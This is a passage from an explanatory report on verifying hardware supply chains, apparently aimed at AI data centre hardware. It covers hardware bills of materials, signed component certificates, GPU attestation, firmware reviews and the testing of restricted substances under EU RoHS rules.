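3. A customer asks whether a component x is in the list. The operator replies with a proof that x ∈ S or that x ∉ S.
4. The customer checks the proof against c. If the supplier had altered the list after publishing c, the proof would fail.

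Every customer can see the same c, so the supplier can't give one list to regulators and another to customers. Sorger and colleagues tested the system on more than 43,000 real SBOMs, and every step took well under a second. Some information still leaks because software packages often depend on other packages in publicly known ways. On average, a proof that a component was absent revealed fewer than two other components.

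Adapting this to hardware would be difficult. In zkSBOM, the public log links the commitment to a hash of the software, a digital fingerprint that anyone can calculate from the file. A circuit board has no such fingerprint, so the buyer could receive a valid proof about a different board's list. Inconsistent names would also cause problems. If the list contains RTZ1234LPIGE4453 and the buyer asks about RTZ-1234-LPIGE4453, the operator can truthfully prove that the requested name is absent. To search for a barred company, the parties would have to include company names in the hidden set and agree on their spelling. If Hazel's list was wrong from the start, every proof based on it would be valid but misleading.

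### Machine-readable formats

A buyer with thousands of products needs HBOMs that software can read. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began as ways to describe software. CISA compared its 47 HBOM fields with both formats and found direct CycloneDX equivalents for only ten of them, and for none of the fifteen location fields. Companies can add their own fields, but the recipient then has to know what each one means.

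Both formats have since gained more support for hardware. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) made version 1.7 an international standard that covers hardware components. CycloneDX's sample record for a temperature and humidity sensor includes the serial number, lot number, production time and position on the circuit board. With records like this, Hazel's customers could tell the March cards from the September ones. The sample has no entry for a foundry or a packaging site.

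CycloneDX version 2.0 could help with that. The project planned to release it in autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval to follow in December. The new version lets sellers record where each material came from, by region and percentage, and which company carried out each step from mining to assembly. The project also says buyers will be able to use these records to assess the risk of supplier substitution. Hazel would still have to find out which plant packaged its controller chip before it could record it.

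SPDX (2026) released a test version of its own hardware and supply chain features in January, as part of version 3.1, and warned that some could change. SPDX's *News & Announcements* had listed no final release by early September. One use SPDX proposes is a scheme to catch counterfeits. A chip factory would give each chip a unique number, every company that handles the chip would scan it into a shared ledger, and the final user would check the chip against the ledger. This would give buyers evidence about individual chips, as long as every company in the chain took part. A seller can also digitally sign an HBOM file so that the buyer can detect later changes.

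### Adoption since 2023

Governments have gone further with SBOMs than with HBOMs. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) cites a tracker with 88 standards and regulations on SBOMs, but describes HBOMs as a subject of discussion. Friedman and Leiserson credit the progress of SBOMs partly to early agreement between governments, software companies and researchers on a small set of minimum elements. Without such a set, they argue, customers don't know what to request and toolmakers don't know what to build. Their argument concerns bills of materials for AI models and data, but it also applies to CISA's HBOM template, which lets each buyer and seller choose the relevant fields from each category.

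Zhang and colleagues report that HBOMs have already helped companies comply with rules on devices such as internet-connected surveillance cameras. CISA has moved its 2023 press release to an archive of material that may not reflect current policy, but the framework is not labeled this way.

India has come closer to a minimum set. CERT-In's guidelines of July 2025 list about 20 elements for an HBOM, including a serial number, manufacturing date and test results, and call for the same details on parts within parts. The minimum elements do not include the packaging site. CERT-In also recommends audits to find undeclared components, and asks vendors to state whether a newly discovered vulnerability affects a product. It recommends that government bodies and essential services make HBOMs a condition of purchase, but AZB & Partners' *CERT-In's New BOM Guidelines* (2025) notes that the guidelines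 are not legally binding.

In the United States, the strongest demands for bills of materials come from defence. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025), suppliers to the Golden Dome missile defence programme will have to provide a complete bill of materials covering hardware, software, firmware, microelectronics, chemicals and raw materials. Officials decided not to require one for the federal ban on certain Chinese semiconductors.

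In July 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that calls for a broader defence rule. The White House's *Securing America's Defense Supply Chains and Ensuring Domestic Acquisition of Critical Materials* (2026) directs the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, to require a "complete indentured Bill of Materials" for purchases it considers relevant to national security. "Indentured" means nested, and the list must trace every component and material back to the origin of its raw materials. The requirement applies to contractors at every tier. The order does not mention CISA's template and leaves the format to the department's own data standards. It also lets the government show the lists to outside advisers who agree to protect confidential information.

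The department has until mid-January 2027 to write the guidance, and then another 90 days to issue regulations, which should avoid placing an undue burden on small businesses. Full compliance will be hard because a company can get an answer from every supplier it asks and still be unable to confirm where the metal came from, as NVIDIA's minerals report showed. If Hazel sold its network card for one of these programmes, it would need a parts list from Fir for the transceiver, another from the maker of the laser, and so on down to the mine.

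## Signed component records for servers and chips

A buyer with a complete hardware bill of materials still needs to know that nobody altered the file in transit and that it matches the particular unit delivered. Some makers of servers and chips now address both problems by signing a separate component record for each unit. For servers, this record is usually a platform certificate, which also identifies a security chip inside the machine. The buyer runs a tool that compares the certificate with the hardware that arrived.

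Intel Transparent Supply Chain, which Lenovo sold as an option on its servers, covers whole machines, while AMD's Device Provenance Service covers individual chips. The companies' descriptions show only what they offer. The best independent evidence on whether such checks work comes from a project at NIST, the US standards agency.

### What a digital signature proves

To sign a component record, the maker calculates the file's hash, which changes if anyone alters even one character. The maker then combines the hash with a private key, a secret number, to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the file. Without the private key, nobody can in practice produce a valid signature for a different file.

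The buyer also needs to know whose public key it is using. A digital certificate links a key to a name, and the certificate's issuer signs it with another key, which may have its own certificate. This chain of certificates ends at a root key that the buyer has chosen to trust, such as Dell's or Intel's.

If the signature is valid, the buyer knows who issued the record and that it has not changed since. The record may still have been false when the maker signed it. Suppose a counterfeiter prints Birch's name on a voltage regulator, and a server maker enters "Birch" in its record and signs. The signature check will fail if a reseller later changes the entry to "Cedar", but it will succeed if nobody changes the file, even though "Birch" is wrong. *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (2024), an article on software, likewise describes the purpose of signing a bill of materials as proving that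 the list has not changed.

A signature makes it hard for the maker to deny having issued the record, which could help a buyer who later sues over a false entry.

### How Lenovo and Intel made the record

Lenovo describes a process that starts before the server exists:

1. When Lenovo's suppliers or factories assemble a motherboard, the production software generates a list of every part on it, down to the resistors. The list gives each part's number and origin, and its serial number if it has one.
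2. Workers building the server scan the barcodes on its components, such as processors, memory modules and drives. This produces a second file, for that particular server.
3. An Intel tool runs on the finished server and records the components that software can identify, along with their firmware and settings. It also reads the identity of the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that stores cryptographic keys.
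4. Lenovo sends all the data to Intel, which signs it and posts it on a website. The buyer downloads the data and a tool for checking it.

The TPM connects the record to one machine. The TPM's manufacturer gives each one a unique key, called an endorsement key, and a certificate for that key. The platform certificate refers to the TPM's certificate, so it matches only a machine containing that TPM. In an example from *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022), the report on the NIST project, HP issued the platform certificate and Infineon made the TPM. Lenovo solders the TPM to the motherboard, which makes it difficult to move to another machine.

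Intel signs data that Lenovo has collected, and the process does not require Intel to see the server. The record's accuracy depends on Lenovo's scanners, the labels on the parts and the suppliers who applied them.

Lenovo withdrew the option from sale in October 2024. Its support table lists the option for some older servers, but for none of the seven models Lenovo classes as "GPU rich". Intel still offers Transparent Supply Chain to manufacturers. Intel's main example is now another Lenovo service, ThinkShield Build Assure, which Meta uses to check employees' devices. Dell has a similar service, Secured Component Verification, for its PowerEdge servers.

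### How the buyer checks the delivered machine

According to Diamond and colleagues, Dell's tool works without an internet connection and makes its checks in a fixed order. It first checks the signature on the certificate and follows the chain up to Dell's root key. It then sends a challenge to the server's management controller, which must answer using that machine's private key. An attacker could copy a genuine certificate onto another server, but that server could not answer the challenge. Finally, the tool reads the server's components and compares them with the certificate.

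Suppose someone intercepts a server in transit and replaces a memory module, a capacitor and a simple voltage regulator. The factory had recorded all three parts, as Lenovo's process would. The buyer's tool would produce something like this:

| Part | Factory record | Delivered server reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory module, slot 4 | Serial number 5512 | Serial number 8037 | Mismatch |
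| Network card | Serial number 2290 | Serial number 2290 | Match |
| Capacitor | Part number C-47 | Nothing | Not checked |
| Voltage regulator | Part number VR-9 | Nothing | Not checked |

A memory module has a small storage chip that holds its model and serial number. The server's firmware reads these at startup, so the tool flags the replacement. A capacitor only stores electric charge and cannot report anything, and neither can a simple voltage regulator, so the server would have passed if the attacker had left the memory alone.

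In the NIST project, Intel's tool read components including the motherboard, processor, memory modules, power supplies, drives and network devices. It treated the motherboard as a single item. Lenovo's record listed parts down to individual resistors, but no software could check those entries on the delivered machine. An inspector could open the server and compare the markings on its parts with the record, although a replacement with the right markings would still match.

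The memory check also has a weakness, because an attacker who knows the original serial number may be able to program it into the replacement. Diamond and colleagues tested Seagate hard drives that offer better protection because each has its own private key. Intel's tool sends the drive a timestamp to sign, and a fake drive with a copied serial number could not produce the right signature.

A growing number of components can prove their identity and report their firmware through a common protocol, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). It is now an international standard, ISO's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). A part needs its own electronics and a key to use SPDM, so the protocol does not work for simple parts such as capacitors.

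Legitimate repairs cause the same mismatch as tampering. If a technician replaces a faulty memory module, the server no longer matches its certificate. The owner or a reseller can then issue a delta certificate, which records the change and refers to the original. Dell instead has its technicians generate a new component list, which Dell signs.

The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that maintains the standard for platform certificates, lets any organisation issue them. The buyer's tool therefore needs a rule about which issuers to accept. If it accepts certificates from a dishonest reseller, the reseller can swap a module and document the swap as an upgrade.

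### What the comparison assumes

The comparison cannot detect a part substituted before the factory scans it, because the factory's record will list the substitute and the delivered server will match. Dell describes its service as "last-leg assurance", covering the journey from its factory to the customer. For earlier stages, Dell relies on approved suppliers, inspections and labels. It puts its own labels, which record a part's supplier, country of origin and date of manufacture, only on certain high-risk components.

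For the same reason, a match is weak evidence that a server complies with a ban on a particular chip maker. A barred chip that the factory installed on purpose would appear in both the record and the machine, so the buyer would still have to search the record for the maker's name.

The maker must also protect its signing key. Someone who stole the key could alter a server and sign a new record to match, although with Dell's servers they would also have to pass the challenge to the management controller. In the NIST project, Dell signed its laptop certificates with a hardware security module, a device designed to use a key without revealing it. The buyer must protect its list of trusted root keys, because an attacker who could add a key to it would not need to steal Dell's.

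Diamond and colleagues started their test machines from a clean operating system loaded over the network, so malicious software on a machine's own drive could not interfere. The firmware that reports the components is harder to protect. The serial numbers still came through it, so an attacker who had changed the firmware could have made it return the numbers in the certificate, whatever parts were installed.

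A TPM can help because it stores hashes of the firmware that runs when the machine starts. The buyer can compare these with the maker's signed reference values, if the maker publishes them. Diamond and colleagues left this comparison for future work and used a commercial scanner to look for unexpected or outdated firmware.

The TPM itself may have flaws. In 2026, AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* reported two vulnerabilities in the Trusted Computing Group's sample code for TPMs. One could let an attacker obtain a credential for a fake TPM key and use that key to falsify the proofs a TPM gives about its machine. The attack requires a high level of control over the machine, which someone who intercepts a server during delivery may have.

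Some servers have no TPM unless the buyer orders one. The US National Security Agency's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023) describes the TPM as typically an add-on in servers. If the TPM is a removable module, an attacker could move it to another motherboard. The check on the TPM's key would still succeed, so the tool would have to detect the change from the motherboard's reported serial number.

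### What the NIST project tested

Diamond and colleagues tested laptops and servers from several makers, including a Dell PowerEdge R650, an HPE ProLiant DL360 and a server built on an Intel board. The project was independent of any one seller, but the manufacturers whose products it tested supplied the hardware and much of the software, and worked with NIST under research agreements.

To imitate a swapped component, the team gave Intel's tool the factory record of a different machine. The tool rejected that record and, in a second attempt, the wrong platform certificate. In another test, the team changed the virtual hardware of a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and their monitoring system detected the change. They didn't exchange a physical part in either test, but they did remove the cover of an HP laptop, which locked itself until an administrator intervened.

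These results show that the tools can reject the wrong record and detect a change in the reported components, but not how often a skilled attacker would get past them. Diamond and colleagues say their analysis was neither a comprehensive test nor a red-team exercise, in which testers act as attackers. They also excluded any protection that a customer cannot verify electronically, which rules out the capacitor and the simple regulator. They list no AI servers among the machines and no accelerators among the components for Intel's tool. Intel says its factory record now covers add-in cards, which include some accelerators.

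The NSA guide applies this approach to purchasing. It recommends that contracts require the manufacturer to supply a platform certificate, and any reseller that changes the hardware to supply a delta certificate. The buyer should test each machine on arrival, preferably on an isolated network, and return any that fail. The NSA suggests testing a random sample at first, then every machine once the process is automated.

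Testing every machine avoids the sampling problem in the SL5 draft, and an automatic test costs far less than X-raying each one. The test would detect an altered accelerator only if the alteration changed something the tool could read.

### AMD's records for individual chips

AMD's record goes further back than a server's parts list, to the production of the chip. The customer scans a barcode or enters a serial number, and AMD returns a signed HBOM for that device. The HBOM includes the production lot, the wafer, the die's position on the wafer and the factory's location. AMD uses the draft hardware format from SPDX 3.1.

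A signed component record is more useful than a product-level HBOM for a restriction on origin, because it should show which factory made the particular chip. It could also help a customer find the chips affected by a fault in one production lot.

AMD's second service, HBOM Endorsement, is for customers who already have an HBOM, such as a server buyer who received one from a reseller. AMD compares the HBOM with its own records and signatures, and confirms whether AMD issued the information and whether anyone has changed it. An HBOM would fail this check if a reseller had replaced "China" with "Taiwan" in the factory field.

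Looking up a chip by its serial number doesn't prove that the buyer has that chip. A counterfeiter could copy a genuine serial number onto a fake, and the buyer would receive a genuine HBOM for a chip that is somewhere else. Reading the number electronically from the chip is safer than scanning a label, but it still isn't proof.

The service initially covers only AMD's own silicon, with subsystems to follow, so its accelerator records may not yet cover memory stacks made by other companies. A server buyer would also need separate records for the circuit board, power components and network cards.

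### Device attestation on AI accelerators

Device attestation uses a key to prove an accelerator's identity, instead of relying on the serial number it reports. NVIDIA introduced it on data centre GPUs mainly for confidential computing, which protects a customer's data while a cloud company's machines process it. The customer wants proof that a GPU is genuine and in a secure state before sending it private data.

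*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), a study of how NVIDIA's system works, describes a device identity key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip. Five certificates link the GPU to NVIDIA's root key. A typical check goes as follows:

1. The customer's software sends the GPU a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
2. The GPU returns a signed report with measurements of its firmware and configuration, together with its certificates.
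3. A verifier, which may be the customer's own software or a service run by NVIDIA, checks the signature and the certificates, including whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them.
4. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that firmware and driver.

The result is a series of true-or-false answers. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists some of them, such as whether the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the one in the report. Some other parts in an AI rack can also prove their identity. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers three generations of its network cards, its BlueField-3 data processing unit, and the switch chip that connects GPUs.

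Attestation and a signed component list from the factory catch different substitutions. If someone replaces a GPU in a rack with another genuine NVIDIA GPU, perhaps a used one, the replacement will pass attestation because it has a valid key, but its serial number won't match the list. A fake with a copied serial number will match the list but fail attestation. To connect the two checks securely, the list should include the identity in each GPU's certificate as well as the serial number on its label. Dell already does something similar for the TPM and the management controller.

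Neither check covers the voltage regulators next to the GPU. Attestation also does not show where NVIDIA's suppliers made and packaged the chip, so it cannot replace an HBOM when a restriction concerns origin. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that attestation does not establish where the GPU is now either.

The customer has to trust NVIDIA at almost every step. NVIDIA makes the GPU, vouches for its identity and supplies the reference values. Customers who use NVIDIA's cloud service also rely on NVIDIA to make the comparison, and the service collects their IP addresses and the GPU's unique identity. A customer can run its own verifier instead, and would need to if its accelerators had no connection to outside networks. Customers who do this still depend on NVIDIA's keys and reference values.

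A check can also fail when nobody has tampered with the hardware. Some of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs have faulty memory channels, which the company can permanently switch off by blowing fuses in the chip. The GPU then works normally, but its measurements change. NVIDIA warned that older drivers did not recognise the change and could fail attestation, and advised customers to upgrade to its corrected driver. Before NVIDIA explained this, a security team would have had trouble telling a repaired GPU from one that someone had tampered with.

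### Outside reviews of firmware

Attestation cannot show whether firmware is free of flaws, so someone has to examine the code. A former chief security officer of Microsoft's Cloud and AI Security group, writing for the security firm IOActive (2023), recalled that Microsoft required a clean security report for every device before putting it in a data centre. Microsoft's staff and outside testers reviewed each key device, but the process did not scale well.

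Other data centre operators needed similar reviews, so the same device could go through the process several times. In 2023, the Open Compute Project, an organisation through which companies share data centre designs, launched a common scheme called S.A.F.E. to reduce the duplication. Google was a founding member.

The device maker hires a reviewer approved by the Open Compute Project. According to NCC Group, one of the approved firms, the review starts with a threat model, a description of the attacks that the device should withstand. When the maker changes the firmware, a reviewer can examine only the changes. IOActive (2026), another reviewer, gives the maker a confidential report and produces a shorter, digitally signed one for publication. Its most demanding reviews cover resistance to physical attacks, such as disturbing a chip to make it malfunction in a way that helps the attacker.

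The device maker chooses and commissions these outside reviewers. Firms that want to become reviewers begin with a self-assessment, as ThePrint reported from the launch announcement, and the Open Compute Project then decides whether to approve them. NCC Group helped design the scheme and cautions that it assures buyers only that a review took place using a common approach. Buyers still have to read the published report and decide whether its scope and findings are good enough for their purpose.

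The scheme has reached some important firmware in AI servers. AMI put the open-source editions of its startup firmware and its management controller firmware through reviews in 2024. Microsoft reported that AMD had prototyped a short public report for its MI300X accelerators. NCC Group also reviewed Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that measures firmware and provides the basis for attestation.

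Microsoft presents the reviews as a complement to attestation. A data centre operator could use attestation to identify the firmware version an accelerator is running, then look for a published review of it. After an update, attestation could confirm that the new firmware came from the maker, but the old review would not cover the changes.

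## Restricted substances: declarations checked by audits and tests

The automatic checks on a delivered server don't cover its capacitors, but a laboratory can measure what they contain. The EU has limited hazardous substances in electronics for about twenty years under its Restriction of Hazardous Substances (RoHS) rules. Manufacturers rely mostly on supplier declarations to show that they comply, while government inspectors buy finished products and test them. As a result, there are public figures, rare for hardware restrictions, on how often products exceed the limits despite their paperwork.

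### The limits and the exemptions

The European Union's current law, *Directive 2011/65/EU* (2011), covers IT equipment, including servers. It restricts ten substances: lead, mercury, cadmium, hexavalent chromium (a toxic form of the metal), two families of brominated flame retardants (PBB and PBDE), and four phthalates, which soften plastic. The limit is 0.01% by weight for cadmium and 0.1% for each of the others.

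These percentages apply to each "homogeneous material", meaning a material of uniform composition or a mixture that cannot be separated by mechanical means such as unscrewing, cutting or grinding. In a cable, the copper, the insulation around each wire and the outer sleeve count separately. If a 30-kilogram server contains one 10-milligram joint of traditional tin-lead solder, which is about 37% lead, that lead makes up roughly a hundred-thousandth of one percent of the server's weight. The server still fails, because the solder's lead content is about 370 times the limit.

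The directive exempts lead from this rule where manufacturers have no reliable substitute, for example in solder with a very high melting point, in some glass and ceramic components, and in copper alloys containing up to 4% lead. One exemption covers the solder between a die and its package when the die or the silicon layer beneath it measures at least 300 square millimetres, as in many AI accelerators.

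For IT equipment, the printed end date for that entry was July 2021, but under the European Commission's *Exemptions Procedure*, an exemption stays valid while a renewal request is pending. The Commission says decisions take 18 to 24 months. It received requests for high-melting solder in January 2020, according to a text published by the Council of the European Union, and the decision appeared in November 2025. GreenSoft, which sells compliance software, reports that industry requested another renewal the following month, so the new end date of June 2027 no longer holds.

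A supplier may also rely on an exemption that has expired. The directive still lists an exemption for lead in server solder with no end date beside it, but a separate article limited old exemptions of this kind to five years from July 2011 for IT equipment, unless the Commission renewed them. A supplier who cites the exemption today should have to show why it still applies.

### From a part declaration to the CE mark

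Two standards set out how suppliers exchange this information. IPC-1752, from the electronics trade association IPC, defines a computer-readable declaration with several levels of detail. In its simplest class, the supplier answers yes or no to a statement such as "this part complies with RoHS". In the most detailed class, the supplier lists the substances in each homogeneous material and their weights. IEC 62474, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines a similar format and comes with a public database of substances to declare, which its maintainers update as laws change.

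Like an HBOM, the detailed declaration can still be searched when the rules change, as they did when the EU added four phthalates to the six substances it originally restricted.

The server manufacturer collects the evidence in a technical file. Under the European standard EN IEC 63000, the manufacturer decides how much evidence each part needs based on how likely the material is to contain a restricted substance and how much it trusts the supplier. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, declaring that it has demonstrated compliance with the limits, and puts the CE mark on the product. No outside body has to examine the file first. The manufacturer must keep the file and the declaration for ten years and show them to the authorities on request.

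By signing, the manufacturer takes responsibility for the whole product, including parts from companies it has never dealt with. A firm that sells a server under its own name counts as the manufacturer even if another firm designed and built it. Importers must make sure the manufacturer has prepared the file, while distributors mainly check for the CE mark and the accompanying documents. Authorities presume that a CE-marked product complies unless they have evidence that it doesn't.

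### What an audit checks

A verification audit works back from the signed declaration towards the product. For the imaginary network card that Hazel makes, an auditor might proceed as follows:

1. **Scope and part list.** The auditor fixes the version of the card and the laws that apply, then obtains the BOM. Solder, glue and coatings need to be on it too, although companies often treat them as factory supplies and leave them out of the part list.
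2. **A declaration for every part.** Each part number needs its own declaration or a clear place in a wider one. Approved substitutes need one as well. If Hazel sometimes replaces Dogwood's memory chip, a declaration from Dogwood alone leaves a gap.
3. **Date and revision.** The declaration must match the current revision of the part and the current law. One that covers only the original six restrictions is out of date, because the phthalate limits have applied to most new equipment since July 2019. The auditor also checks that each exemption still applies.
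4. **Evidence.** The auditor asks what the supplier relied on when signing, such as a full material list, a laboratory report or only a declaration from its own supplier.
5. **Supplier risk rating.** Hazel should ask more of a new supplier of soft plastic cables than of an established chip maker. The auditor checks whether a high-risk rating actually led to more evidence or testing.
6. **Change control.** The directive requires manufacturers to keep series production in conformity when designs change. The auditor picks a recent change, such as a new solder, and looks for a new declaration dated before production began.
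7. **Tests on selected parts.** The auditor takes parts from stock or from finished cards, concentrating on risky materials, and sends them to a laboratory.

The exemption for leaded steel shows why the third step takes care. An entry that allows up to 0.35% lead in galvanised steel ends on 11 December 2026. Its replacement allows 0.2%, and only in steel galvanised in batches by dipping it in molten zinc. A bracket with 0.3% lead could therefore lose its exemption when the entry ends, even if the bracket and the supplier's declaration stay the same.

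Laboratory reports also need a close reading. *Test Report* (2025), by the testing company SGS and available on the chip maker NXP's website, found that a silver-coloured sample from Tanaka Electronics Singapore met the limits for all ten substances. The sample was "submitted and identified by the applicant". SGS can vouch for its measurements on that sample, but the report doesn't establish that Tanaka's later deliveries have the same composition. An auditor should check that such a report refers to the right material and is reasonably recent.

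An auditor can complete the first six steps without opening a card, and a consistent set of false documents could pass all of them. The paperwork is still worth checking first because it takes little effort to examine and its gaps suggest which parts to test.

### X-ray screening and laboratory tests

Testing usually starts with X-ray fluorescence (XRF). An XRF instrument sends X-rays into a material, causing its atoms to emit X-rays at energies characteristic of each element. The instrument measures these X-rays to identify the elements near the surface and estimate their amounts. A reading is quick and usually leaves the part intact.

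XRF identifies elements, whereas some of the limits concern particular compounds:

| Restricted substance | What XRF shows | What the laboratory still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Lead, cadmium, mercury | The element and its approximate amount | The exact concentration, if the reading is near the limit |
| Hexavalent chromium | Total chromium | Whether the chromium is in the toxic form |
| PBB and PBDE | Total bromine | Whether the bromine belongs to a restricted flame retardant |
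| Four phthalates | Nothing useful | Whether they are present, and how much |

A high bromine reading may come from a legal flame retardant. Phthalates consist of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen. XRF instruments of this kind don't measure these elements well, and ordinary plastics also contain them, so soft plastic needs chemical analysis regardless of the XRF result.

Small parts can also give misleading readings because the instrument measures a spot that may be wider than a solder joint. If solder with 0.3% lead fills a fifth of the spot and the rest is lead-free, the average reading is roughly 0.06%, which appears legal. A thick coating can hide the material beneath it. The reading can also be too high if the spot includes leaded glass from an exempt component next to the joint.

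An XRF reading that clearly shows several percent lead in ordinary solder is strong evidence of a breach. A reading within the limits is good evidence about the metals at the points measured, but it can't show that the whole product complies.

### What government inspectors have found

The European Chemicals Agency's *REF-10 project report* (2023) describes a campaign in which authorities in 26 countries checked 2,407 products during 2022, from jewellery to paint strippers. Electrical products had the highest failure rate, with 170 of the 329 checked (52%) breaking at least one rule, compared with 18% of all products. Most of these breaches concerned RoHS, and the main fault was lead, which exceeded the limit in 160 of the 325 products checked for it. Chargers failed more often than cables (58% against 30%).

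Each authority chose its own products and substances, and many looked for items that were likely to fail. The European Chemicals Agency thinks the high failure rate for lead probably reflects inspectors' skill at spotting suspicious solder joints. Methods also varied, since inspectors could use a laboratory, an XRF screen or the company's own test report. The agency's *Workshop on the results of REF-10* reports that participants later asked for guidance on whether authorities may use screening methods in market surveillance.

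In this sample, products made inside the European Economic Area broke the RoHS limits about as often (52%) as those from outside (47%), so a buyer could not have avoided the problem by choosing European products.

Kemikalieinspektionen's *EU gemensamt projekt om Reach och import (REF 12)* (2026) covers the agency's later campaign on imports, but it gives no newer rate for electronics because inspectors checked mostly jewellery, toys, textiles and shoes. A separate EU programme provides a newer rate. JACOP's *Nevarne snovi v pripomočkih* ("hazardous substances in gadgets") reports on 173 products that authorities in 13 countries bought between July and September 2025, with a price ceiling of €25 and an average price of about €10. An accredited laboratory screened each product at 15 points with XRF, then used chemical analysis where the screening suggested a breach or was unclear.

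Of the 173 gadgets, 86 (50%) failed. Lead or cadmium was over the limit in 82, mostly in solder, and phthalates were over the limit in 51, mostly in the soft plastic of cables and plugs. JACOP also gives a failure rate of 87% for lead and cadmium, but this covers only the 94 or so samples chemically analysed for those metals. Apparently a dozen samples that looked doubtful under XRF were legal, which is a good reason not to reject a part on a screening result alone.

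Failure rates differed widely depending on where the authorities bought the products. Figures in the European Commission's *Electronic products tested for hazardous substances* imply that 71% of the gadgets bought online failed, against 36% of those from shops. Kemikalieinspektionen's *Tillsyn 3/26* (2026) reports a similar gap among online sellers in Sweden, though it covered toys, jewellery and soft plastics as well as electronics. It found that 72% of articles from drop-shipping stores (which hold no stock and have a supplier post the goods) failed, compared with 26% from ordinary online shops.

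Kemikalieinspektionen, the Swedish chemicals agency, also tests home electronics every year or so. In its 2024 campaign, 66 of 177 products (37%) failed, according to SGS's *Kemi publishes report on restricted hazardous substances in consumer electronics* (2025). Kemikalieinspektionen's *Tillsyn av hemelektronik 2025* (2026) reports 63 failures among 209 products (30%). The lower rate may not mean the market improved, because the mix of products changes from year to year. Twelve of the 209 products were also part of the JACOP campaign.

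The agency screened most products itself and sent selected parts to a laboratory. It sent no parts from a product if the screen found no restricted substance or the product had no other material worth testing. The 30% would therefore exclude any breach the screen missed.

Of the 63 products that failed in Sweden, 52 had a CE mark. Kemikalieinspektionen takes this as a sign that the manufacturers had not made the required checks, and warns buyers not to rely on the mark alone. But the mark still carries some information, which becomes clear when the failures are set against the number of products with and without proper marking. These figures follow from the totals in the two reports:

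| Campaign and marking | Tested | Over a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, CE mark present | 195 | 52 (27%) |
| Sweden, CE mark missing | 14 | 11 (79%) |
| JACOP, required markings in order | 132 | 50 (38%) |
| JACOP, markings missing or faulty | 41 | 36 (88%) |

In both campaigns, products with faulty marking failed more than twice as often as the rest. Poor paperwork is therefore a good reason to test a product, but there was little reason to skip the test when the paperwork was good, at least for goods this cheap.

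These rates do not describe servers, because the inspectors chose products they expected to fail and none of the campaigns reports separate results for servers. A company selling servers to cloud providers probably has a much lower failure rate, since its customers audit it and it would lose a great deal if a product were withdrawn. The findings are more useful as a guide to where faults occur, because servers also contain solder and plastic cables, and a server maker may buy its cables from small suppliers several tiers away.

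They also show that a declaration needs the right scope. In ten of the Swedish products, inspectors found short-chain chlorinated paraffins above the legal limit, mostly in cable plastic. A different EU law restricts these substances, so even a truthful RoHS declaration doesn't cover them. Most companies the agency interviewed knew about RoHS, but fewer knew about the other law.

Breaches often had mild consequences. In the European Chemicals Agency's campaign, authorities most often responded with written advice, and they imposed no sanction in 53% of cases across all product types. The Swedish campaign led to 17 reports of suspected environmental crime. The Swedish agency notes that ignoring the rules lowers a company's costs, and a firm selling ten-euro gadgets may find it cheaper to risk having a product withdrawn than to test it.

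### Two thousand declarations

Even careful suppliers make mistakes, and a server maker relies on a great many of them. Suppose a server has 2,000 different parts, each with its own declaration, and each declaration is right with probability 0.999. If the errors are independent, the probability that all of them are right is

0.999^2000 ≈ 0.14.

If a file contains 2,000 declarations and each independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong declarations is 2,000 × 0.001 = 2, and about six files in seven contain at least one. To have a 95% chance of a file with no errors, the manufacturer would need an error rate of about one declaration in 39,000. GreenSoft advertises "99.9% Data Accuracy" for the supplier data it collects, which would match the 0.1% error rate in this example if it meant one wrong declaration in every thousand.

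A declaration can be wrong even when the part is compliant. The supplier may have cited an expired exemption when another one applies, or attached the declaration for an earlier revision of the same part. But a single material over the limit makes the server non-compliant, even if every other declaration is correct.

The assumption of independence is also unrealistic. A supplier usually prepares all its declarations in the same way, so a misunderstanding about one part affects the declarations for others. Several cable makers may buy plastic from the same producer. When an exemption ends, every declaration that depends on it, from many suppliers, becomes outdated on the same day.

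Suppose 100 suppliers each provide 20 of the 2,000 parts, and each supplier has a 0.001 chance of getting all its declarations wrong and otherwise gets them all right. The probability that the whole file is right rises to 0.999^100, or about 0.90. The expected number of wrong declarations is still two, but a file with any errors now has at least 20.

If errors are independent, an auditor who checks one declaration learns nothing about the others. When errors cluster by supplier, the auditor in this simplified example could find every supplier with wrong declarations by checking one part from each of the 100 suppliers instead of all 2,000 parts. In practice, a supplier may be wrong about only some of its parts, so the auditor would check more parts from suppliers of solder, cables and other risky materials.

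### Why substances are easier to verify

Excess lead stays in the solder after a server leaves the factory, so an inspector can buy the server years later and measure the lead without the manufacturer's help. A second laboratory can repeat the test. The law sets the limits, and IEC 62321, an international series of test methods, specifies how to measure each substance. A false declaration about lead therefore leaves evidence in every unit sold, but a false declaration of origin may not.

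Laboratory tests can also catch errors that nobody in the supply chain knew about. Kemikalieinspektionen found PBDE in the hard plastic of two products and lead in some cable plastic, and suggests that poorly checked recycled material could be the source. A supplier using such material might sign a declaration in good faith because it had never added the substance. A test would contradict the declaration even though a review of the supplier's purchasing records would probably support it.

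Testing everything remains impractical. If each of 2,000 parts contained five homogeneous materials, a full check for ten substances would require 100,000 test results. Each result would apply only to the unit tested, so the manufacturer would still depend on its suppliers to keep using the same materials.

Measuring a material's composition may not settle whether its use is legal. Solder that is 90% lead may be lawful inside a power component but unlawful in the joint between that component and the circuit board. A laboratory can report the percentage, but someone who knows the design has to identify what the solder is for and which exemption, if any, still covers it.

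## The US federal ban on certain Chinese semiconductors

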